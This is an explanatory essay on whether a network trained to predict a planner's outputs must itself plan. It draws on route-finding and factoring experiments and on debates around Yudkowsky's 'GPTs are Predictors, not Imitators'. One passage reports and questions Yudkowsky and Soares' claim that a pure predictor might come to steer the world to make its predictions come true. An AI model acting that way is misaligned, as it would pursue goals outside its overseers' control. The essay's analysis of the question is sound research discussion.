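# Does predicting an optimizer's outputs require doing the optimization?

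## Background: prediction, planning and imitation

Most large AI models start out as predictors. Engineers train a neural network on a large body of text, game records or logs, adjusting its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to whatever comes next. Much of that material came from people and programs pursuing a goal, such as a chess engine searching for a winning move, a navigation program searching for a short route, or a mathematician searching for a proof. A network that predicts such material well can also produce good moves, good routes and sometimes good proofs. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety disagree about whether the network has to search for them itself. The answer affects what we should expect to find inside a language model, especially one trained on a stronger model's outputs.

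The generator is the process that produced the data, such as a person, a chess engine or another model. The predictor is a network trained to assign high probability to what the generator outputs next. A planner is an optimizer that chooses its outputs by comparing the expected results of its options. Some generators are planners, but others, such as a roulette wheel, are not.

Suppose a route-finding program uses a street map to compare possible routes between a start and a destination, then prints the shortest one as a list of turns. A network is trained on millions of these trips to predict the turns. Its training data include each trip's start, destination and printed turns, but not the program's comparison of routes. Here the route-finder is both generator and planner, and the network is the predictor.

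In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They computed shortest paths between pairs of intersections and trained a network from scratch on 2.9 million of the resulting lists of directions. When they tested the network on pairs of start and destination that were not in the training data, 97% of its routes were the true shortest path.

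### What the loss rewards

A network of this kind reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words but here are single turns. In next-token prediction, the network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens. A lower loss is better, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2.

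Suppose the route-finder prints north, east, north. The table gives the penalties for one network early and late in its training, with invented probabilities.

| Turn printed | Early probability | Penalty (bits) | Late probability | Penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| east | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| north | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| average | | 1.11 | | 0.18 |

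The network's loss depends only on the probability it gave to the turn that the route-finder printed. The loss is zero for a probability of 1 and about 6.6 bits for a probability of 0.01, so it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. It also penalizes a network that predicts east, north, north when the route-finder printed a different route, even if both routes are equally short.

Even a perfect predictor can have a loss above zero. Say two routes tie, and the route-finder flips a coin between setting off north and setting off east. A network that gives each option 0.5 pays 1 bit whichever way the coin lands, and no network can do better on average. A network that gives north 0.8 and east 0.2 pays 0.32 bits half of the time and 2.32 bits the other half, which averages 1.32. The 1 bit comes from the coin and the extra 0.32 is the network's own shortfall. In general, if p is the generator's distribution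 over the next token and q is the predictor's, then

expected loss = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/q)

where both sums run over all possible next tokens. The first sum is the entropy of the data, which no predictor can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals p. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call it excess entropy, and they point out that nobody can work it out from the loss alone. One also has to know how uncertain the generator was. Their example is a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain who feared violence, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that wavers 50–50 between the councilmen and the demonstrators pays 1 bit, all of it shortfall.

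A model's shortfall on ordinary text can be a small part of its total loss. Arora and Goyal quote a curve fitted to the loss of the Chinchilla family of language models. It adds a constant of 1.61, which represents the entropy of text, to two terms that shrink as the model and its training data grow. Making both ten times larger roughly halves these two terms but may barely change the total. Arora and Goyal argue that the two terms capture a model's misunderstandings. If so, a tiny improvement in total loss can accompany a large improvement in predicting the few tokens that took real thought to produce.

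A route-finder that always prints the same route for the same trip is a simpler case. Its output has no entropy, so all of the network's loss is shortfall, and training rewards any change that brings the network's routes closer to the printed ones. This assumes that the network can see or learn whatever information the route-finder uses. If the program uses live traffic data that never appears in the network's input, the network can't fully predict the turns, and the resulting loss counts as entropy. A fixed street map is also missing from the input, but the network can learn it from enough routes.

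Neither sum depends on how the network arrives at q. Two networks that output the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one of them compares routes and the other has memorized them.

### One pass and many passes

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, which is a single run from input to output. The data go through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and each layer works on what the layers before it computed. The designers choose the number of layers, which is the same for every input. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 61 layers for the larger of its two models and 43 for the smaller one, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a network with 40.

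An ordinary route-finder repeats a loop, and it runs more iterations for a harder trip. The network has the same few dozen layers for every trip, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in one pass. It gets a new pass for each turn it outputs, but the later passes can't help it choose the first turn, and that choice may require working out most of the route.

A model can get around the cap by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it produces joins the input for the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier steps. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain as a form of working memory. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, do a vast amount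 of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence unless they use a chain of thought. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* let users choose between a mode that answers directly and two that write out reasoning first, one at greater length than the other.

So the question "can the network plan?" is incomplete unless it specifies how many passes the network gets. A network might be unable to find a route in one pass but able to find it over a thousand, by writing out its search as text.

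### Learning from a teacher

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is the generator and the student is the predictor. The training data may contain only the teacher's answers, or it may also include reasoning traces, the chains of thought that led to those answers.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, compared the two kinds of student using a classical planner, A* search (pronounced "A star"), as the teacher. A* finds shortest paths by keeping a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. For each place, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. It picks the place with the smallest sum, adds that place's neighbours to the list, and repeats until the place it picks is the goal. The researchers logged these operations as tokens. They trained some networks on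 mazes followed by the solution, and others on mazes followed by the search log and then the solution.

The networks trained on the search logs found optimal plans more often than larger networks trained only on solutions, and needed a tenth as many training examples. The gap was narrower in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto docks, where networks with 45 million parameters solved 90.8% of puzzles optimally when trained on the logs and 86.8% when trained only on solutions. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage to on-demand computation, because a network that writes out a search can make more passes on a harder problem.

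That explanation is plausible, but a later experiment complicates it. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks on half a million mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A network trained only on solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type, and one also trained on the correct A* logs solved 79.9%. A third network, trained with each maze paired with the log from an unrelated maze, solved 83.3%. None of the logs it wrote before its correct answers was a valid search of the maze it was solving. Training on search logs can evidently help a network a great deal without teaching it the search procedure. These were small networks trained from scratch, though *Beyond Semantics* reports broadly similar results after further training of an existing language model with 8 billion parameters.

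Developers also distil in ways that go beyond copying a teacher's text. For *DeepSeek-V4*, they first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding. They then trained a single student on its own outputs, pulling its probabilities towards those of the specialists. The penalty is again a KL divergence, but with the two distributions exchanged. It therefore penalises the student for writing text to which the specialists assign low probability, rather than for assigning low probability to text a teacher wrote.

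### Three claims about a network that predicts a planner

Suppose a network reproduces the route-finder's routes almost perfectly, and someone concludes that it has learned to plan. That could mean several things.

It could mean only that the network's outputs match the planner's. Anyone can check this by testing the network on trips that were not in the training data, as Vafa and colleagues did.

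It could mean that the network computes as the planner does, by representing candidate routes, comparing their lengths and picking one. But a network might output the right routes without doing any of this. It might have learned a function that maps a trip directly to the next turn, which researchers call amortized optimization. Or it might rely on a shortcut, meaning any computation that matches the generator's outputs on the training data without the steps that produced them.

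It could also mean that the network has goals, as the planner does. A goal-directed system chooses actions, across varied situations, because of the outcomes it expects from them. Even if a network does compare routes, it doesn't follow that it has goals. A chess commentator can work out White's best move without caring whether White wins, and a network could in principle compare routes in full only to predict the planner's printout.

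The Manhattan networks show that a model can produce outputs like a route-finder's without doing the same computation. Vafa and colleagues forced detours on the network trained on shortest routes. Without detours, 99% of its routes were valid, meaning they used real streets and ended in the right place. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut that to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. A route-finder would have replanned from its new position after each detour.

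Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later examined networks of the same kind in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). In the one trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read the taxi's position from the network's internal activity at only 12.7% of intersections. They also found a "goal compass", an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which influences the choice of turn. This seems closer to heading the right way along familiar streets than to comparing routes. But a rough compass hardly explains why 97% of routes were exactly the shortest, so the network probably contains something that these methods missed. The figure for position also depends on the method. Vafa and colleagues, who used a different readout and averaged over trips rather than intersections, had recovered the position 91% of the time.

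Outputs can also make a network look worse than it is. Another of the Manhattan networks was trained on random walks, and when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its outputs, they got a tangle of impossible streets. Beckmann and colleagues found a faithful map inside the network, with 99.6% of intersections reliably readable. They traced its mistakes to moments when it lost track of its position. A random walk does no planning, but the network trained to predict it had by far the better map.

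The training objective doesn't determine what is inside a network either. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares training with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. The comparison is a good reply to the people he is arguing against, who dismiss language models as mere next-token predictors, because rewarding prediction can produce internal workings very different from a table of word frequencies. But it gives no reason to expect that training will produce a planner in particular, let alone a planner's goals.

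The dispute is therefore about two inferences. The first is that if a system matches a planner's outputs, it computes as the planner does. The second is that if it computes as the planner does, it also has goals as the planner does.

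## The "predictors, not imitators" argument and its premises

The idea that a network must plan to predict a planner grew out of an argument that predicting what a human will write is a different task from writing it, and may take abilities the writer lacks. This was a reply to many people who reasoned that if training makes a language model copy what humans write, the model can't become more capable than those humans.

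The best-known version of this reply is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) In a short form that he credits to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, text is a shadow of the processes that caused it, so learning to predict text means learning to predict those processes. For the route-finder, the process is the search through the street map and the shadow is the list of turns. But a shadow leaves out a lot, and it's unclear from the metaphor how much of the object one has to reconstruct to predict its outline.

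The pseudonymous writer janus had already made some of the same points in "Simulators", a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. janus used "simulator" for any model trained to predict its data, whatever its architecture and whether the data are text, pixels or game states. janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, which carry the world forward from one moment to the next without being any of the things in it. A language model carries a text forward in a similar way, and it can produce a character with goals without having those goals itself. janus also held that what a model can learn from its data is limited by the structure of the world that all the data together reflect, not by the most capable person in the data, though extracting that structure might be hard.

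### Yudkowsky's examples

Yudkowsky uses "imitator" for a system that only has to produce something typical. He has in mind an older training method, the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes that pass if a second network can't tell them from real examples. Cross-entropy loss is stricter because it depends on the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Yudkowsky's extreme case is a list of large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. Such a list is easy to write by multiplying primes together, but predicting the factors that follow each number is very hard.

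His other examples are closer to ordinary writing. People make mistakes, and the network has to predict those too. Suppose a pupil adds 47 and 38, forgets to carry, and writes 75. An imitator could get by with making errors about as often as the pupil does, but a predictor is scored only on the probability it gave to 75, so it does better if it can model both correct addition and how this pupil goes wrong. If the pupil forgets to carry in one sum out of five and the network can't predict which, its best policy is to put 0.2 on the wrong answer and 0.8 on the right one, for an average loss of 0.72 bits. A network that could predict from the rest of the page which sums the pupil would get wrong could bring that loss close to zero. Yudkowsky compares such a network to an actress who knows you well enough to reproduce your mistakes in her performance without being as error-prone as you are.

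People also spend hours or days writing text that a language model has to predict at once, in what Yudkowsky guesses to be 200 sequential steps for GPT-4. He mentions a rap battle that takes a human an hour to write. If the writer picked a rhyme first and built the line towards it, predicting the line's opening words well means anticipating a choice that came out of several drafts. The loss would reward a network for doing that, but the example is also a reason to doubt that a network can, since a few dozen layers don't leave room for an hour of sequential thinking.

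In the last example, someone makes up random words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted on social media, and assigns a 20% probability to "mongo". If we treat the word as a single token, the mind's log loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for a one-in-50,000 guess. The speaker did nothing difficult, because anything they said would have been a human utterance. The mind had to infer, in extraordinary detail, who was speaking. Yudkowsky thinks this inference is much harder than saying the word, and he doubts that the mind would make it by first becoming able to be any human and then choosing which one to be. A person can likewise predict how a flint handaxe will chip without behaving like a handaxe.

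He says explicitly that no GPT of the time could do this. If the choice was determined by noise in the speaker's brain that left no trace anywhere else, the remaining loss is irreducible entropy.

Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking like humans. He ends by calling GPTs predictors, not imitators or simulators.

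### Does the post describe the task or the model?

Several readers took this as a claim that predicting text is harder, in some absolute sense, than what human brains do. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had only meant to rebut the belief that an AI trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it, because copying humans would never require an ability that humans lack. He agreed that prediction is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both have to be solved perfectly.

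*Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2024) reports two experiments on web text, and people did consistently worse than relatively small language models in both. One measured how often the top guess was right. The other measured perplexity, which converts the cross-entropy loss into the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. These results fit Yudkowsky's narrow claim, but they aren't evidence that small models think better than people. A model can score better on average by being slightly more accurate on thousands of commas and stock phrases, and still do worse on the few words that took thought.

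When LessWrong users reviewed the post in 2024, one reviewer called it a motte-and-bailey, an argument that defends a safe claim and then treats a bolder one as established. The safe claim is that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, and the bolder one is that the trained GPTs are predictors rather than imitators or simulators, which the reviewer considered an open question. The reviewer saw a similar move from "being human isn't enough to solve GPT's task" to "GPT's task is harder than being human". The reviewer thought the second claim was wrong because the task of being human also leaves room for more than human ability, since a cleverer person would do better at most of the things people try to do.

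Another reviewer accepted the post's conclusion but called its reasoning locally invalid because it compared the difficulty of two tasks that can't be ranked so simply. In reply, the post's defenders read Yudkowsky as describing what happens to a model that already has roughly human ability. Improving would still lower its loss, so training still pushes it to improve. On this reading, "harder than being human" means only that human ability isn't enough for everything the loss rewards. One defender added that the same holds for practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi, though many people get it wrong.

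That answers the complaint about difficulty but not the one about the finished model. One defender granted that you can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach, but replied that this was beside the point because the post was about what training rewards. On that reading the post is right, and even the reviewer who called its reasoning invalid accepted its claim. But a claim about what training rewards doesn't support the post's last line, which is about what GPTs are.

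### Four premises about planners

None of Yudkowsky's examples is specifically about planning. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, another forum post, uses chess to connect prediction to planning. Training scores the network on one move at a time, but a player chose that move by looking ahead, so looking ahead can help the network predict it. Four premises are needed to get from this to the conclusion that the network does look ahead.

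1. The loss keeps rewarding skill up to the generator's level and beyond it.
2. Below some level of loss, nothing cheaper than planning will do.
3. The network can hold that computation, given its number of layers, its size and the number of passes it gets.
4. Training finds it.

We can state these premises more exactly using the formula for the expected loss. Let D be the network's shortfall, the Kullback–Leibler term, averaged over the kind of inputs it trains on. Premise 1 means that whenever D is above zero, some change in the network's predictions would lower its loss. Premise 2 means that, for some threshold d > 0, any computation of practical size with D below d involves planning. Premise 3 means that some setting of the network's parameters brings D below d, and premise 4 means that training reaches such a setting.

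Premises 2 and 4 together imply the conclusion. Premise 4 requires premise 3, and premise 1 is the main reason for believing premise 4. If a network already exists and somebody has measured its shortfall, premise 2 alone is enough to show that the network plans when D is below d, however it came to do so. But we would need to know both D and d. Nobody knows the entropy of human text well enough to work out D, and nobody has a general method for calculating d.

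When the generator is a planner, the words "and beyond it" in premise 1 refer to skill at predicting the planner's outputs, not skill at planning. If a network is trained on the games of a mediocre chess engine, anything that helps it foresee the engine's blunders lowers its loss, and foreseeing them may require more understanding of chess than the engine has. But the network's loss would rise whenever it put its probability on a better move than the one the engine played.

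One can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Suppose one in 20 of the route-finder's turns is hard because a river blocks the direct way. A network that knows roughly which way the destination lies assigns the correct turn a probability of 0.99 when the turn is easy and 0.5 when it is hard. Its average loss is about 0.064 bits per turn, and the hard turns account for 0.05 of that. So nearly four fifths of the loss that training can still remove comes from turns where heading straight for the destination fails. Comparing whole routes would remove that loss, but the network might also remove it without comparing routes, by learning where the bridges are and a rule for when to head for the nearest one. If there is a threshold for the streets of Manhattan, it may lie very close to perfect prediction, since the network that found nearly all the shortest routes there still went wrong after forced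 detours.

### What the 2023 post supports

Almost everything in Yudkowsky's post supports premise 1. The pupil's slips, the rap battle and the made-up word are all cases where the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond ordinary human skill.

The post gives some support to premise 2, since Yudkowsky writes that GPT-4 has to model the thoughts behind the text. His handaxe example counts against it, though. If someone can predict a stone without being like a stone, perhaps a network can predict a planner without being like a planner. One could reply that a stone doesn't work anything out, whereas a planner's output is the answer to a problem, and whatever reliably produces the answer has solved the problem. I would accept that reply, but solving a problem doesn't have to involve planning, since an amortized function also solves it. Yudkowsky's expectation that GPTs won't think like humans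 is also hard to reconcile with any version of premise 2 on which the network copies the generator's procedure. That leaves a weaker version, on which the network does some planning, perhaps in a form the generator never used.

The post contains more reasons to doubt premise 3 than to accept it. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't learn to factor large numbers, and his point about 200 steps is about how little sequential computation a network can do. He says almost nothing about premise 4, remarking only in passing that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training, differs from natural selection.

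A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say. The loss can't settle this question. The commenter suggests asking a model for the outcome of a news story, then asking it to predict a human who reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second request gets better answers, a good part of the model's ability comes from the human reasoning it reproduces. The same test would work for chess. A network might search for a strong move inside a single pass, or it might find one only while writing out the analysis a strong player would write. Either could be called planning, but only the first would be hidden from a reader of the text.

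### Later versions of the argument

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a student interviews a physics professor, who thinks in silence and then answers. Predicting the answer means predicting how the professor will understand the question, what they know, and how they will apply that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI able to predict a novel answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

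This is much closer to premise 2 than anything in the 2023 post, and the requirement that the answer be new rules out memorization. But the argument has a gap, because training scores one token at a time, and by the tenth sentence of the answer the network has the professor's first nine in its input. Much of an answer may follow easily once the professor has named the right principle, so a network could have a low average loss on the transcript by following the idea without having come up with it. The argument holds only if the loss is also low on the few tokens where the idea first appears.

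On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares make the bolder claim that training an AI purely to predict would eventually make it steer. They expect it to need internal parts that direct its attention to what matters for a prediction, and they add that changing the world is often a good way to make predictions come true. But directing its own attention is very different from steering the world, and they offer little argument here that the first would lead to the second.

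A companion page, *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, gives the example of a medical report on a patient who has become confused and shaky. The report is about to state the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The doctor only has to write down the result, but the network has to predict it from the case so far. It gives "elevated" 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word is "normal". Its loss on that word is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated", and training shifts its internal numbers slightly towards whatever favoured "normal". Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a very small model might learn only to write medical-sounding gibberish, which concedes that premise 3 can fail. They think larger models have got past this stage, based on how they compare with doctors on benchmarks. They also point out that language models write far more convincing Jane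 Austen than older programs that predicted each word from the previous two or three. That is good evidence that language models don't rely on this crude shortcut, but it doesn't rule out the many others a network could use.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the board game Go to show that training can find patterns that humans missed. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning from human games and from games against itself. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games and overtook the best players within three days. This is weak support for premise 4, because both systems learned from winning and losing as well as from predicting moves. Their designers had also programmed them to search over future moves, so the networks didn't have to discover planning for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely much on the example either, and write that nobody knows whether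 language models will learn such patterns well enough to automate science.

People were still making the argument in 2026. *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token*, a LessWrong post from May, links to Yudkowsky's post. A newsletter article from the summer, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, adapts the medical example to a new disease among bat farmers. The doctors write down what happens without understanding it, while a network that keeps improving its predictions ends up, "at some point", with a theory of the disease. That phrase combines premises 2, 3 and 4. The article's evidence is that an old Llama model from Meta answered three when asked how many faces each half of a cube has, and that current models get it right. But current models have also had other kinds of training, so prediction may have contributed little to the improvement.

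Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* offers a more useful case. A child who hears a teacher say "three plus three is" can reliably predict the next word only by learning to add. Alexander thinks language models acquire real procedures in the same way, and he describes Anthropic's research into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model has to count the characters in the line and compare the count with the line's width. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position on a curve in six dimensions and makes the comparison by what amounts to a rotation. This case fits the argument, since predicting line breaks depends on a count and training produced a mechanism that counts. But the researchers had to examine the model's internals to learn this, because they could not have inferred it from the loss alone.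 Counting characters also takes far less sequential work than comparing routes.

All these versions start from a network that learns by predicting existing text, but the chatbots people use are now also trained in other ways. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) contrasts that stage with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and a program scores the outcomes. This second stage makes a token more likely because it was part of an attempt that earned a high reward. A model can therefore learn to plan because planning gets better results, whether or not prediction would have taught it to. The four premises still apply to the first stage, and to a student that learns only from a fixed set of a teacher's outputs. But someone who finds a planner inside a finished chatbot can't attribute it to prediction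 without also examining the model from before reinforcement learning.

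## When predicting is harder than producing

Premise 1 is that the loss rewards skill up to the generator's level and beyond it. The loss can reward a network for abilities the generator never used, which is more surprising than rewarding it for catching up. The clearest cases come from mathematics, where we can calculate the size of the reward.

### Multiplying and factoring

In Yudkowsky's list, each product is followed by its prime factors. Suppose whoever wrote the list made each product by multiplying two random 512-bit primes, each about 154 decimal digits long, and listed them in random order. Cryptographers believe that recovering the primes from the product is extremely hard, and much of modern encryption relies on this.

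About one in 355 numbers of this length is prime, which leaves roughly 2^502 candidates for the first prime. A predictor that can't extract anything useful from the product has to spread its probability over nearly all of them, so its loss on the first prime is about 502 bits. Its loss on the second is zero, because it can divide the product by the first. A predictor that can factor has a loss of 1 bit on the first prime, since either factor could come first, and zero on the second. Being able to factor therefore reduces the loss by about 501 bits a line, although the author never factored anything to write it.

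If the author puts the primes first and the product last, being able to factor doesn't help a predictor. Every predictor has a loss of about 1,005 bits on the two primes, which the author chose at random, and any predictor that can multiply can then predict the product with no further loss. A perfect predictor would also have a total loss of 1,005 bits with the product first, 1,004 of them on the product, because the total entropy of a line doesn't depend on the order of its parts. The order changes the total loss only for predictors with limited computing power.

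*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pairs the factoring example with one about hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled code that is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. Anyone can choose some texts, hash them, and write a list with each code followed by its original text. A network that is given the code first has to reverse the function or guess. Suppose the person writing the list always picks from a million common passwords. A predictor that can't use the code has a loss of about 20 bits per password. It could avoid nearly all of that loss by hashing every common password and comparing the results with the code, but this takes up to a million times as much work as writing the list did.

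### The same data in a different order

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, tested a small version of the factoring example on real networks. They generated 100 million lines, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product, and trained two copies of a network with about 400 million parameters. One copy read each line with the primes first, and the other read it with the product first. The table shows their results converted to bits.

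| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Network, primes first | 13.0 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect predictor, product first | 0 | 0 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Network, product first | 0.03 | 12.1 | 31.1 | 43.3 |

The network given the primes before the product learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The network given the product before the primes extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime. Once it had that prime, it could work out the smaller one almost perfectly.

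Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the hardness of factoring, but numbers this small are easy to factor. An ordinary program can find the answer almost instantly by trying each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000. Only about 46 million pairs of such primes exist, so the training list must have repeated many of them. Learning this easy calculation would have greatly reduced the network's loss, but the network still didn't learn it. That fits premise 1, but it's a reason to be cautious about premises 3 and 4.

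They made the same comparison on ordinary text. In English, a network predicting each token from the ones after it had a loss 0.76% higher than one predicting it from the ones before, and in French the difference was 2.65%. The gap was in the same direction in all eight languages they first tested, and it grew when the networks could see more text at once. Since the entropy is the same in both directions, the backward network's loss must exceed it by at least the gap, which in English is about 0.03 bits per token. We can rarely put a lower bound on a language model's excess loss without knowing the entropy of text. But the bound is small, and we can't tell from it what the network would have to learn to remove the excess.

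Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proved that order can matter to any predictor with limited time. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to some data X and finish within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected loss. They call that loss the time-bounded entropy. The length of the chosen program is the "epiplexity", their measure of how much structure a learner with that much time can extract from the data.

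Their theorem concerns a one-way permutation, a function that assigns each n-bit string its own n-bit output and is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y the function's output on X. For predictors whose running time grows no faster than some power of n, the total prediction loss is higher when predicting Y and then X than when predicting X and then Y. As n grows, the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

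This is because sampling from the predictor's probabilities gives a guess at X. If the predictor's expected loss on X given Y is L bits, the guess is correct with probability at least 2^−L. If L grew only as fast as log n, the guesses would be correct often enough to contradict the assumption that the function is infeasible to reverse.

The theorem assumes that one-way permutations exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also doesn't show how often data outside cryptography behaves like this.

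### Making a choice and inferring it

In these examples the generator makes a choice and works forwards from it, while the predictor has to recover the choice from its results. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, measured the generator's advantage exactly in a much simpler setting. They studied processes that emit 0s and 1s, where the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. For every such process they compared the smallest memory that can generate it with the smallest that can predict it, measuring memory as the entropy of the machine's internal state.

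One example is a process that outputs 0s and 1s, repeating its last symbol 55% of the time and switching 45% of the time. A predictor has to keep track of the last symbol, which takes 1 bit because 0 and 1 are equally common. A generator needs less memory. After a 1, it flips a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 0.45. After a 0, it flips the same coin 82% of the time and outputs another 0 the other 18%. This produces the right probabilities, and the generator only has to remember whether to flip the coin or output a 0. It flips the coin 91% of the time, so its memory has an entropy of only 0.44 bits. It saves memory by sometimes fixing the next symbol in advance, and an observer can't see when it has done this.

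Prediction never takes less memory than generation, because anything that has the right probabilities can generate the process by sampling from them. The difference is largest when the process is close to a series of independent coin flips. It can't exceed 1 bit for these two-symbol processes, and any computer can do both tasks easily. Ruebeck and colleagues show that the two tasks can differ in principle, but their result is about memory rather than computation and doesn't show how large the difference is for text.

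Finzi and colleagues tested whether networks would learn to recover values hidden from them. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. Each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They started with 32 random cells and applied an update called rule 30 four times. The networks had to predict the result with the first h starting cells missing from their input.

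To generate an example, the computer only applies the rule four times. The networks' loss fell to h bits, the entropy of the missing cells, but the computation they needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. That is what we'd expect if a network tried all 2^h possible starting rows and ruled out those that conflicted with the output so far.

An easier experiment used sequences built from eight different symbols. For each sequence, a random table gave the probability of every symbol following every other. The networks saw part of the table, then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. To predict well, a network had to look up the probabilities it could see and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The final losses matched those of a predictor that does both, and the networks seem to have learned to look up probabilities before they learned to estimate them.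 The program that generated the sequences had the full table, so it never had to estimate anything.

This is good evidence for premise 1, because the networks acquired an ability that the generator didn't use. Finzi and colleagues inferred the networks' strategies from their losses, without looking inside them. That inference is reasonable because they could calculate the loss each strategy should give, but nobody can do that calculation for human text.

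They also suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best predicting program can be than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor gets more time to run. With unlimited time, the difference in length would disappear, because a short program could try every possible hidden choice.

### What a limited network gets from an unlimited task

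In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit called it a type error to compare the difficulty of predicting text with the difficulty of being a human. Human brains also spend some of their effort predicting sensory input, an idea he develops in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. Perfectly predicting either the signals from a human retina or the text on the internet would require understanding practically everything in the observable universe.

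A fairer comparison would specify how well each task must be done, but Kulveit doubts that this would clearly rank the tasks by difficulty either. People would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 would have failed to do the human task as well as people do.

His more important objection is that we can't infer much about what a network will learn from what the loss rewards. Brains and networks both have limited resources and have to use them where they reduce error the most. People would gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn very little about people from that. Kulveit thinks a mind with limited resources would spend little effort on predicting which nonsense word somebody will make up next. But he thinks the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to emulate the process that caused them. If he's right, that gives some support to premise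 2, since emulating a planner might also be the simplest way to predict what it does.

The automaton experiments support his main objection. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates, using three rules that are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. With rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result almost perfectly. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly with more training. With rule 30, they made no progress. The starting row fully determined the result in every case, so all of the loss on rule 30 was shortfall, which a perfect predictor would have eliminated.

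Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a related point in the same discussion with a variant of rock paper scissors. You see your opponent's move before choosing yours, but the move is encrypted with RSA, a system that would fail if someone could factor large numbers quickly. The opponent has to add random padding, or you could encrypt all three moves yourself and compare. A perfect player has to break the encryption, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a trained player wins a third of its games, you can't infer anything interesting about that player from the difficulty of perfect play.

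Christiano expects predictors to become much smarter than humans in the limit. He objects that GPT-4 was nowhere near that limit, and that reaching GPT-4's loss on its task is probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the post's point isn't obvious to most people, and mentioned skilled Google engineers who accepted it after hearing the hash example. This is a fair defence, because the example shows that a predictor can need abilities its generator lacks, even if no network will ever reverse a hash.

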